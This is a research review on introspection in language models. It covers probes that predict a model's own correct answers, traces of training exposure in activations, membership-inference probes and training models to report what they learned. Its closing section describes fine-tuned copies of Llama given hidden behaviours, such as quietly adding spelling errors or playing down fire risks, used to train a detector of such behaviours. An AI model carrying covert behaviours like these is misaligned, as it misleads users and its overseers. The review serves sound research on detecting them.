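Researchers can often predict from a model's activations, before it starts answering, whether its answer will be correct. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes to predict whether Google's Gemma 2 models would recall particular facts, such as who directed a film. The probes had AUCs of about 0.90. They did more than detect whether the model had learned about the film at all, since models often recalled some facts about a subject and not others. But Tamoyan and colleagues didn't test whether another model's activations could predict the same results, so the signal might not be specific to the model.

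Much of the signal that predicts whether a model will answer correctly can come from the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with only 22.7 million weights and no access to Llama 3 8B to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The encoder's AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions. On ParaRel, one of the six, it reached 0.826, while a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.888. On questions about subjects that hadn't occurred in the training questions, the figures fell to 0.576 and 0.703, because both had relied heavily on which subjects Llama was good at.

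A small encoder is a weak comparison, however, because it knows few facts itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used other language models for comparison instead. They recorded which questions each model answered correctly on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, and fine-tuned models to predict those results, using the cross-training design described earlier. The predictor saw only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other.

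| AUC for predicting correct answers | Qwen2.5 72B as predictor | Llama 3 70B as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers, question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's answers, question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's answers, question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's answers, question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's success at least as well as Llama did, and much better when it could see Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater factual knowledge. They found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families, in models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. Without fine-tuning, a model could be very poor at judging its own answers. Gemma 3 4B judged its own with an AUC of 0.587, while Qwen3 8B judged the same answers with an AUC of 0.822. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false will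 probably also judge that answer correct.

The question-only test matters most here, because the predictor doesn't see the answer and so can't simply mark it. Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which was 77.6 per cent when Llama predicted itself and 78.2 per cent when Qwen predicted it. But Llama got about 78 per cent of the exam right, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have done as well. AUC is more informative. Averaged over the two large models, it was 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. Two pairs of smaller models differed in the same direction, by less than 0.01. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but a weak private signal would also produce them if something were hiding most of it.

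### How agreement hides private information

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in a model's ability across subjects is specific to that model. One model can therefore predict another's success quite well by judging whether it could answer the question itself.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Masked by Consensus* with an experiment on three models of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered questions from three factual datasets, without access to any documents, and two sets of mathematics problems. For each target model, the researchers trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations at the end of the question, and others used the activations of the other models as they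 read the same question. The researchers also tried the activations of a model built to represent the meaning of texts.

On the full test sets, the target model's own activations gave no clear advantage over other models' activations. Only Gemma's probe did slightly better on factual questions than probes using other models' activations. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they may have represented the questions better.

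The two models in each pair were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. This agreement can hide private information. In a hypothetical example, models A and B answer 1,000 questions, and two probes try to predict whether A is right, one using A's activations and the other using B's.

| Invented example | Questions | Correct predictions from A's activations | Correct predictions from B's activations |
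|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both right or both wrong | 800 | 600 (75%) | 630 (79%) |
| Only one of them right | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 720 (72%) |

The probes on A's and B's activations predict A's success equally well overall. B's activations contain some information about whether B will succeed, which is useful for predicting A's success on the 800 questions where their results match. On the other 200, where one model succeeds and the other fails, that information tends to predict the wrong result for A, so the probe on B's activations does worse than chance. The probe on A's activations still does better than chance on those 200 questions, but they are too few for the difference to show in the total.

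Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe on B's activations could then learn to predict whether B was right and reverse the answer to get A's result.

### Facts but not mathematics

On the disputed factual questions, the probe on the target's own activations outperformed the best outside probe for all three models on all three datasets. The advantage was statistically significant in all nine comparisons, and remained so when Ashuach and colleagues used small neural networks as probes instead of linear classifiers. It was about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect score. For example, if the best outside probe had an AUC of 0.50, the probe on the target's own activations would have an AUC of about 0.525.

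On mathematics, the target's own activations gave no advantage. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the outside probes were usually better. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what the model answering it has stored.

Answer length may also matter, as it seemed to when models predicted their own behaviour. The models had up to 2,048 tokens to solve a mathematics problem but only 32 to state a fact. The activations at the end of a question may contain little information about whether a long calculation will go wrong.

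The advantage on facts was close to zero or slightly negative in the first layers, where activations mostly reflect the wording of the question. It became reliably positive around the tenth to fifteenth layer, roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the way through the layers probed, and then grew. This fits other evidence that models retrieve facts about a subject in their middle layers. On mathematics, no layer gave a consistent advantage.

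Much of the probes' signal came from the model's familiarity with the people and things in a question. In another test, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the model's activations as it processed the list. On the three factual datasets, these probes recovered 54, 75 and 74 per cent of the original probes' advantage over chance.

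### How strong the private signal is

The advantage is consistent but very small. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B as both a fourth target and a stronger rival. The differences they report imply that the probe on Gemma's own activations had an AUC of about 0.75 on all the questions in TriviaQA, one of the factual datasets, but only about 0.53 on the disputed ones. Across the three smaller models and the factual datasets, the AUCs on disputed questions, averaged over layers, ranged from about 0.50 to 0.57, so the probes were little better than chance at predicting which of these questions their own model would get right.

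The comparison on disputed questions is also biased towards the target's own activations. In the invented example, if A's activations contained no private information and gave 50 per cent correct predictions on the disputed questions, they would still beat B's 45 per cent, because B's activations contain information about B's own success that misleads the probe. A gap between the probes is therefore evidence that at least one of the models has private information, but it doesn't show how much belongs to the target. The outside probes lost more accuracy on disputed questions than the target's did, and Ashuach and colleagues argue that these questions therefore aren't merely harder, since greater difficulty should affect all the probes equally. But the same pattern would appear if the outside probes were misled by their own models' private signals.

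With the 32-billion-parameter model included, the advantage remained significant for all four targets on two of the three factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On the third, Mintaka, it was significant only for Llama, and Qwen3 32B showed no advantage. Today's leading models are much larger than any of these. They might store more facts that other models lack, or they might give the same answers as one another more often.

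### From activations to words

A model may not be able to report a signal that a probe can read. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 commercial and open models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and separately had them answer the questions. The models included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes, much as Haiku and Gemini did when asked about rare books. Moran and Whiting then looked at cases where one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. The model that said it could was only slightly more likely to do better, and on factual questions this difference disappeared between models of similar overall ability.

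The models' shared estimate of difficulty was not very accurate either. On questions from SQuAD, a reading test from which Moran and Whiting had removed the passages, it correlated at 0.59 with how hard the questions were for the models. Among questions that divided the models, the correlation fell to 0.23. In most cases, the average of all the models' yes/no answers also predicted a model's success better than its own answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for Haiku's own answers over 20 attempts.

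In mathematics, some models did seem to know which problems they could solve when others couldn't. But these models were trained to reason in writing before answering, and when asked whether they could solve a problem, many of them simply solved it.

Moran and Whiting used different models and questions from Ashuach and colleagues, so the studies don't directly conflict. The private signal in the activations is so weak that a single yes-or-no answer could easily fail to reflect it. Training might help a model report the signal, but the model's reports could come to depend on something else. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5 7B with a score trained to indicate whether the model knows an answer. Of 5,000 trivia questions, the model got 1,149 wrong in all 16 attempts. The score should have been low for all of these, but it averaged 0.41 when the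 wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Only 31 questions were in the second group, but the trend held across the rest.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer may have learned it from an incorrect text. The high score would then be misleading about whether the model knows the truth, but might be a fair sign of exposure. Studies that measure correctness can't detect this because they count a well-learned error as missing knowledge.

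### What a stored fact reveals about training data

Two models can know different facts because of differences in their size, design or training data, or because of chance events in training. Kadavath and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by comparing two models with 12 billion weights and the same design. One was trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After further training on its own record of right and wrong answers, each model estimated its chance of correctly answering trivia questions that only one of the two got right.

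| Average estimate of its own chance of success | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was slightly more confident on the questions that it alone could answer, so the difference in training data had affected what the models reported. Part of this effect could come from training each model on its own record, which might have taught it which subjects it was good at. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's record. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them (AUC 0.872 against 0.846), but both models predicted A's results equally well (0.863).

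Together with the result on disputed questions, this suggests that differences in training data leave a weak trace that other models can't fully reproduce. But the trace concerns facts, and these experiments don't test whether a model can tell where it learned them. For example, a model trained on a local newspaper may know the name of the town's mayor, and may be more confident that it knows than a model that wasn't trained on that newspaper, but it could have learned the name from the council's website.

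Sometimes a fact identifies its source. Mapmakers have added invented streets to their maps to catch anyone who copied them, and a model that knew where a map put such a street would almost certainly have trained on text derived from that map. But an outsider would learn little from the model's confidence that it knows the street, because they could ask where the street is and check the answer with hardly any more computation.

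## Traces of exposure inside a model's activations

A language model computes thousands of activations for every token before it produces the token probabilities used to calculate its loss, and most of the information in those activations never reaches the output. If some of that information depends on whether the model trained on a text, and the loss doesn't already reflect it, the model could draw on evidence that loss-based tests miss.

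### Known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such evidence with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are often easier to interpret than the raw activations.

"Do I Know This Entity?" (Ferrando et al., 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about named basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The study discarded the names in between, then compared how often each direction in the model's activations was active on known and on unknown names.

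Some directions were active almost exclusively on names the model knew, and others almost exclusively on names it didn't, whether the name belonged to a player, a film, a city or a song. The directions in the middle layers separated known from unknown names best. One direction responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Directions for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

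These directions affect what the model says. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally refused to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, it refused almost every time, and it also refused a question about a well-known player. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by weakening the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the question. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

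Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to a signal the model already had. Such a refusal nearly meets Lindsey's standard for a grounded report, because changing the internal state changes the answer.

However, the state concerns whether the model can recall facts, not whether it trained on a document. A name could occur in a thousand documents and still count as unknown if the model got facts about it wrong. Anyone who knows the film could also tell "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men" without looking inside a model.

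### How often a word occurred

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared activations with the training corpus. They used GPT-J and two models from the OLMo family that preceded OLMo 2, all of which have public training data, and counted how often about 10,000 names and other terms occurred in that data.

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a network has to turn its activations for "Miles Davis", $\mathbf{s}$, into activations that produce "trumpet", $\mathbf{o}$. It does this in many complicated steps, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

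$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b},$$

with the same $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for every musician. One way to test the formula is to use it to edit the activations for "Miles Davis" so that the model says "guitar". The better the formula describes the model's computation, the more often such edits succeed.

The formula worked better for relations whose two terms occurred together more often in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82. In OLMo 7B, the formula was reliable once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

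Merullo and colleagues then trained a predictor to estimate from the model how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurred in OLMo 7B's training data, and tested it on relations it hadn't trained on. Given only the probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy, the predictor did little better than guessing the average. When it also had measures of how well the formula worked, about 70 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error fell from 4.2 to 2.1 on a logarithmic scale, or from a factor of about 67 to about 8.

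The activations therefore contain information about frequency that the probability of an answer doesn't. But this information mostly concerns single terms. When the predictor had to estimate how often two terms occurred together, it did little better than guessing the average. A single term's count roughly measures how famous the term is, and an outsider could estimate how often "Australia" occurs in one large corpus by counting it in another.

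The predictor, trained on OLMo, also worked on GPT-J, where 65 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 per cent for estimates made from probabilities and accuracy alone. This could help people study models whose weights are public but whose data is not. Individual estimates can still be far off. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the predictor estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

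### Six stages of invented names

An experimenter has to control what a model learns, and when, to find a trace of exposure that isn't just fame. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 1B in *Fresh in Memory*. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings such as "sjdhf", so the model couldn't recognise anyone from its earlier training. For each person, they wrote question-and-answer pairs about basic facts, such as "When was sjdhf born?" and "1st century BC", and trained the model on four of them.

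They divided the people at random into six groups of about 2,700 and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, going through each group's questions five times. Every name had therefore appeared about 20 times by the end of fine-tuning, but some had appeared much more recently than others. Then they asked the finished model a question that wasn't in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations just before it answered.

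For each stage $k$, they averaged the activations over all the names from that stage to get a point $c_k$. They then projected the six points onto the line through $c_6$ and $c_1$, where they fell in the exact order of training. The choice of line guarantees that the first and last stages are apart, but it doesn't determine where the four in between fall. If the order of those four were random, it would be correct at most 1 time in 24.

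Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random names, and twice with phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and much more varied wording. The averages were in the right order in all four runs, and a direction found using only two of the runs worked for all four. A direction based on only the fifth and sixth stages also put the earlier stages in order, but directions based on neighbouring early stages misplaced a few stages.

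Averages can differ even if individual names are too scattered to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to identify which of two stages a name came from. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the names from those stages and tested them on the rest. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate at distinguishing the first stage from the last, but less accurate on neighbouring stages, especially early ones.

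The result doesn't depend on repetition, since it was equally strong when the model saw five times as many different sentences once each. Qwen models with between half a billion and 3 billion weights showed the same pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, the probes reached about 85 per cent.

### Recency, repetition and something else

The simplest interpretation is that the direction encodes how recently the model saw a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by adding a seventh stage that repeated one of the earlier six. The repeated group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, whereas it would have stayed in place if the direction encoded when the model first saw a name. Names the model had never seen were at the opposite end.

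But the amount of training also matters. When the model was trained on one group 15 times instead of five, that group moved further towards the recent end. The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome similarly mistook frequent items for recent ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in repetition would put the stages in the wrong order. A model that relied on this direction might report that it had learned a much-repeated fact late in training.

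After the sixth stage, the researchers trained the model on all six groups mixed together, going through the whole set 30 times. By the end, the model had seen every group equally recently and equally often, so neither recency nor repetition explains the differences that remained. The averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order. Probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, or 60 per cent in the version with more natural names. Accuracy fell mostly in the first few rounds and hardly changed after that.

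The difference probably persisted because nothing in the mixed training pushed the model to remove it. Training changes weights only in ways that reduce the loss, and a leftover trace of the original order doesn't raise the loss.

### Matching on confidence

The trace could still be an indirect measure of the model's confidence. A model may make more confident predictions after a name it saw recently, or have larger activations, and a probe could use either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether 13 such statistics explained the probes' success in a model fine-tuned in two stages.

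Six of the statistics describe the activations, including their overall size, their maximum and the shape of their distribution. The other seven describe the model's scores for possible next tokens, including how spread out its predictions are. The researchers divided the range of each activation statistic into bins, creating a grid across all six. With 15 bins per statistic, for instance, the grid has $15^6$ cells, or about 11 million, most of them empty. They discarded names at random from each cell until it contained equal numbers from the first and second stages. A probe trained on the remaining names can't learn to associate the second stage with large activations, or with any combination of the six statistics that the grid can distinguish. The researchers then did the same with the seven prediction statistics.

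Discarding names makes any probe worse, so the researchers compared the balanced probes with probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen names. Balancing the activation statistics reduced accuracy more than random discarding did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the prediction statistics had a larger effect at the same few positions. The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced measures of how confident and varied these were. This lowered the probes' accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but it stayed well above chance.

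The two sets of statistics were balanced separately, and small differences can remain within a bin. The experiment also can't rule out every cue in the model's output. The direction that separates seen names from unseen ones also puts the training stages in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that both results could reflect some kind of confidence that they didn't measure.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a model's activations can contain something about its training beyond familiarity cues. The names are random, so fame and style give no clue to when the model learned them. The simplest measures of confidence don't explain the result either. The researchers also trained a model on the same sentences in mixed order from the start, a kind of control that the comparisons between models lacked. Probes on that model's activations were right 50 per cent of the time, which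 is chance.

The model can also learn to report the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took the model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It was right 79.8 per cent of the time on aliases that hadn't occurred in this extra training. It couldn't have memorised those answers or guessed them from the aliases themselves, so they must have depended on a trace left by the earlier training. It is unknown whether a model ever uses that trace without the extra fine-tuning.

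### The name but not the sentence

These results concern when the model learned about a person rather than when it read a particular sentence. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages but used different questions about them in each. The model might learn one person's date of birth in the first stage and another's in the second. Since the model had seen every name in both stages, a probe had to detect when it had trained on a specific question about a person.

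Accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. The signal disappeared after training on mixed data, whereas the signal for names had survived 30 rounds of such training. The activations seem to be a much better record of when a subject last came up than of when the model saw a given sentence.

This is a serious limit because an author or publisher usually wants to know whether a specific text was in the training data. Even the 60 per cent figure was for a question that the model had seen several times in a small, recent round of fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary document may occur once among trillions of tokens.

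It is also unclear whether pretraining leaves a similar record. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so references to a subject such as Vienna would occur throughout training, not at a single date. All the models in the study had at most 8 billion weights, and their fine-tuning data consisted of simple facts in a few formats.

The direction was nearly the same in separate runs with different names, which suggests that pretraining plays some part. The similarity would be surprising if each run had created the direction from scratch, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that it already existed in the pretrained model. A record of recency would help a model predict text if documents on the same subject tended to arrive close together in training, but shuffling should prevent that. The researchers propose using the direction to look for the order of the pretraining data, which would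 be a much harder test.

### Probes for pretraining texts

Several groups have trained probes to detect real pretraining texts. These probes can be even more vulnerable to a bad test set than loss-based tests are, because activations contain a great deal of information about a text's date, style and subject. To be convincing, a probe needs to outperform the loss on members and non-members from the same source.

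Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, were the first to use a language model's activations to detect its training data. They didn't know which texts the model had trained on, so they collected new ones and fine-tuned a copy of the model on half of them. They trained a probe on the copy's activations to distinguish the two halves, then applied it to the original model. With Pythia 2.8B on WikiMIA, the probe had an AUC of 0.698, compared with 0.639 for the model's loss. On a set of arXiv abstracts they built themselves, the probe's AUC was about 0.60. In both datasets, the texts the model hadn't trained on are newer than the ones it had.

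They also ran a fairer test, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on standard sets of questions. Members and non-members came from the same two sets, and the model had seen the members of one set once and those of the other twice. The probe's AUCs were 0.540 and 0.519, compared with 0.480 and 0.499 for the loss. With about 800 texts in each group, chance could easily produce 0.519. The 0.540 is probably a real effect, but another method, which uses only the model's loss on altered copies of each text, reached 0.530.

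In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe for each layer, directly on texts whose membership in the training data they knew. On WikiMIA the probes reached an AUC of 0.99, but a rule that used only the text had already reached 0.987. They also used the texts that Duan and colleagues had taken from the Pile and its held-out portion. For the scores that follow, the test set excluded only non-members that shared more than 80 per cent of their 13-word sequences with the training data.

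| AUC for Pythia 12B | Loss | Reference score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.578 | 0.570 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.577 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.485 | 0.514 | 0.600 |
| Hacker News | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.584 |
| Computer code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.770 |

The probe beat the loss on all seven sources and the reference score on six. This is the best evidence from pretraining that activations reveal more about membership than the loss does, but the probe's scores may be inflated because they seem to come from whichever layer did best. With only 400 texts in each test, the best of dozens of layers would probably score a few hundredths above 0.5 even if none contained any information about membership.

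The probe may also have learned differences created by how the test set was built. The filter removes near-copies from the non-members but not from the members, so the two groups differ slightly in content. This matters most for computer code, which contains many standard passages. With a much stricter filter, the probe's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.580 to 0.980, and Duan and colleagues found a similar rise for Min-K%. A classifier given only the text would show how much of the 0.580 also comes from the choice of non-members.

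Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, tried to avoid the problem with dates by using news articles from a single month, August 2017. Their method needs 100 texts known to be in the training data and 100 known not to be. It finds neurons that are active at least one and a half times as often on one group as on the other, and checks which group's neurons a new text activates more. AUCs on the news articles were as high as 0.997.

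Tang and colleagues altered the non-members by machine to make sure the model hadn't seen them. One program translated them into French and back, another replaced 15 per cent of the tokens, and a third rewrote them. They left the members unchanged. A detector of machine-edited text would therefore get the same scores whether or not the model had trained on the originals. On Liu and colleagues' unaltered arXiv abstracts, the method's AUCs were 0.572 and 0.593.

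Attention patterns have produced similar results. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's attention changes from one layer to the next and when words are removed or replaced. Their classifier reached 0.996 on WikiMIA, where text-only rules do almost as well. On code from the Pile, some attention patterns separated members from non-members more clearly than the loss did. However, the team compared the best of many attention heads with a single loss score, and ordinary tests already work best on code.

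Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful probes so far in *From Representation to Readout*. They required each probe to beat a classifier that saw only the text, and checked that probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. On the harder Wikipedia test, which used old and new versions of the same articles, a probe on Qwen2 7B reached 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. But a language model's activations may reflect whether an article mentions events missing from its training data, which a classifier based on word counts can't detect. So the probe may be detecting unfamiliar facts instead of an unfamiliar text.

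The second test had no gap in dates. Dai and colleagues used Tulu 3, an open model, and compared examples from its later training with similar ones that its developers had left out. The probes reached 0.553 on one set and 0.605 on the other. The test compared the probes with a text-only classifier, so it doesn't establish that they would also beat the loss.

Another model's activations would be a stricter comparison than word counts, as they were for probes that predict correct answers. A similar model that had trained on neither group of texts would represent their style, date and subject about as well as the model being tested. Only the margin by which a probe did better on the tested model's activations would be evidence of exposure.

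### Encoded but not used

Dai and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning a model on a text changes what its activations contain, or only how much of it reaches the output. They measured how well the correct next token could be predicted from the activations at each layer, in two ways. $D$ is the improvement over a simple baseline when a newly trained probe makes the prediction. $U$ is the improvement when the model's own output step makes it:

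$$D = L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{probe}}, \qquad U = L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{output step}}.$$

Applying the model's own output step to the last layer's activations gives the model's ordinary loss. A trace that raised $D$ but not $U$ would be present in the activations, but an observer with only token probabilities could not detect it.

They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared 64 problems from the training data with 64 others. In the deep layers, training raised $U$ by 0.182 nats more for the training problems than for the others, but $D$ by only 0.042 nats more. Most of the measurable trace was therefore in the part that reaches the output. The loss alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.661 after one round of training and 0.908 after two. These figures can't rule out a hidden trace, because a simple probe may miss information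 that is present. $D$ also measures knowledge of the next token rather than of having seen the text.

In another experiment, exposure affected the model's behaviour but not its loss. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem, rewarding the model when its own solution reached the right final answer, so it never trained on the reference solutions. Its accuracy rose from 14.1 to 17.0 per cent on the problems it had practised and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent on the others. Yet the loss on the reference solutions separated the two groups no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.494, and $D$ was almost the same for both.

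The gap in accuracy could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. If it is real, a model could correctly identify a problem from its training even when a loss test on the published solution found nothing. An outsider could still find evidence by comparing the model's accuracy on that problem with its accuracy on similar ones. Today's models go through a lot of this kind of training, so loss may be a poor guide to much of what that training covered.

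### Who else can read the activations

Anyone with the weights can run the model on a text, record its activations and apply a probe, which takes little more computation than running the model alone. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the model would have privileged access over that person only if its answers were more accurate than those of a probe trained on the same labelled examples. The experiments on training order give no evidence that they were. The fine-tuned model named the right stage 79.8 per cent of the time, while probes in the six-stage experiment reached over 90 per cent on the first and last stages. The tasks differ, so these figures can't be compared directly, but probes have an advantage because researchers can choose the layer and token where the signal is strongest.

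The model is better placed than someone without its weights to tell when it was trained on a random name. Neither the text alone nor another model that never trained on the name would help that person. If the balancing experiments are right, common measures of the model's confidence wouldn't fully replace its answer either. Its report could therefore give a user who sees only a commercial model's replies information they couldn't otherwise get.

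However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to train the model on thousands of names labelled with the correct stage to get that report. Someone with a complete record of the training data could produce such labels, but could also look up the answer. The method would be useful mainly to a developer who has records for only part of the data and wants to know about the rest.

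## Training models to report what they learned

The model that could identify the training stage in which an invented name appeared learned to do so from thousands of labelled examples. Those examples may have taught it to report information already in its activations, or to guess in a new way from cues such as low loss. Its answers would be the same in either case, so researchers have to distinguish the two explanations through their choice of examples and what they compare the model with.

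Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-Tuner*, trained models to answer whether a text was in their training data. They kept each model's weights fixed and learned a "soft prompt", a sequence of numerical inputs placed before the question, to make the model answer yes or no correctly on texts with known membership. On six chat models, the average AUC was 0.971, compared with 0.633 for Min-K%, the best of the ordinary tests. For Llama 2, 60 labelled texts were enough to exceed an AUC of 0.95.

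Fu and colleagues think the soft prompt restores traces of pretraining that chat training had weakened. But their members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and their non-members describe events after 1 March 2024. Sixty examples are enough to teach a model to answer no to anything about 2024, and a classifier that only counted words did about as well on an older benchmark with the same design. They could have tested for this by training the same soft prompt on a model that had seen neither group of articles.

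### Counting diary entries

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, invented their texts so that date and fame could not serve as clues. They made up diarists with one to eight diary entries each. Every entry had a heading, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and one to eight random details, such as "Time: Morning". Each entry was a separate training document, so no document included the total number of entries a diarist had written.

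Prato and colleagues trained the models on all the entries and, at the same time, on requests to recall all of a diarist's entries in order. For 90 per cent of the diarists, the training data included this request with the correct answer. They used the other 10 per cent for validation and testing. The models had trained on those diarists' entries, but never on a list of them together. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no errors and no extra entries.

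Prato and colleagues tested three families of models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, with between 7 million and about 3 billion weights, on sets of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. With 8,000 diarists, the small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing more, and gave a seemingly random number of details within each entry. Larger models tended to get both numbers right, and did as well with eight entries as with one. Flan-T5 models showed this improvement with size only on a larger set of diarists. An OPT model with 125 million weights, trained on 32,000 diarists, answered 92 per cent of the test questions perfectly. Guessing would get the number of entries right one time in eight.

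Every model did better when Prato and colleagues merged each diarist's entries into one document, and the Flan-T5 models became almost perfect. In this version, a model only has to recite one document until it ends. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from combining information the model learned from separate documents.

Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about a diarist. A model could also produce the right number of entries by stopping when no further entry is probable. The numbered headings make this easy, because after Tom's fourth entry the model only has to compare the probability of "Tom's Diary Entry 5" with the probability of stopping, and the heading will be improbable if Tom has no fifth entry. This explanation fits one of their tests, in which models given an answer that began with the first and third entries continued with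 the fourth. The models seem to follow the numbers in the headings without counting the entries they have written.

An outsider could use the same signal by giving the model the words "Tom's Diary Entry" and looking at the probability of each number from 1 to 8. A model that had memorised four entries should put nearly all the probability on 1 to 4. Someone without access to probabilities could sample many continuations and note which numbers come up. Prato and colleagues ran neither check, so their experiment doesn't show that the model's answer is better than an outsider's estimate, but it shows that a model can combine separate exposures into an accurate count that nobody could guess from the diarist's name.

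The training also looks more like teaching a new ability than uncovering an existing one. The 125-million-weight OPT model reached 82 per cent even without pretraining, and the smallest Pythia model scored 46 per cent without pretraining but 22 per cent with it. When Prato and colleagues taught the entries first and the recall task afterwards, the models forgot the entries. Training on the questions may therefore have affected how the models stored the entries as well as how they retrieved them.

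The models are also small and old, and they were trained on the entries many times. Prato and colleagues wanted to include the diaries in the pretraining data of a much larger model and train it on the recall task later, but they lacked the computing power.

### One add-on for many models

Other researchers have trained models to report changes in their behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made almost 700 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One copy brought up tidal pools in any context, another added errors when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks.

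The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In each training step they attached the adapter to several fine-tuned copies, asked each a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct description more likely. The same adapter had to produce a different answer for each copy, so it had to use whatever fine-tuning had changed in that copy. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

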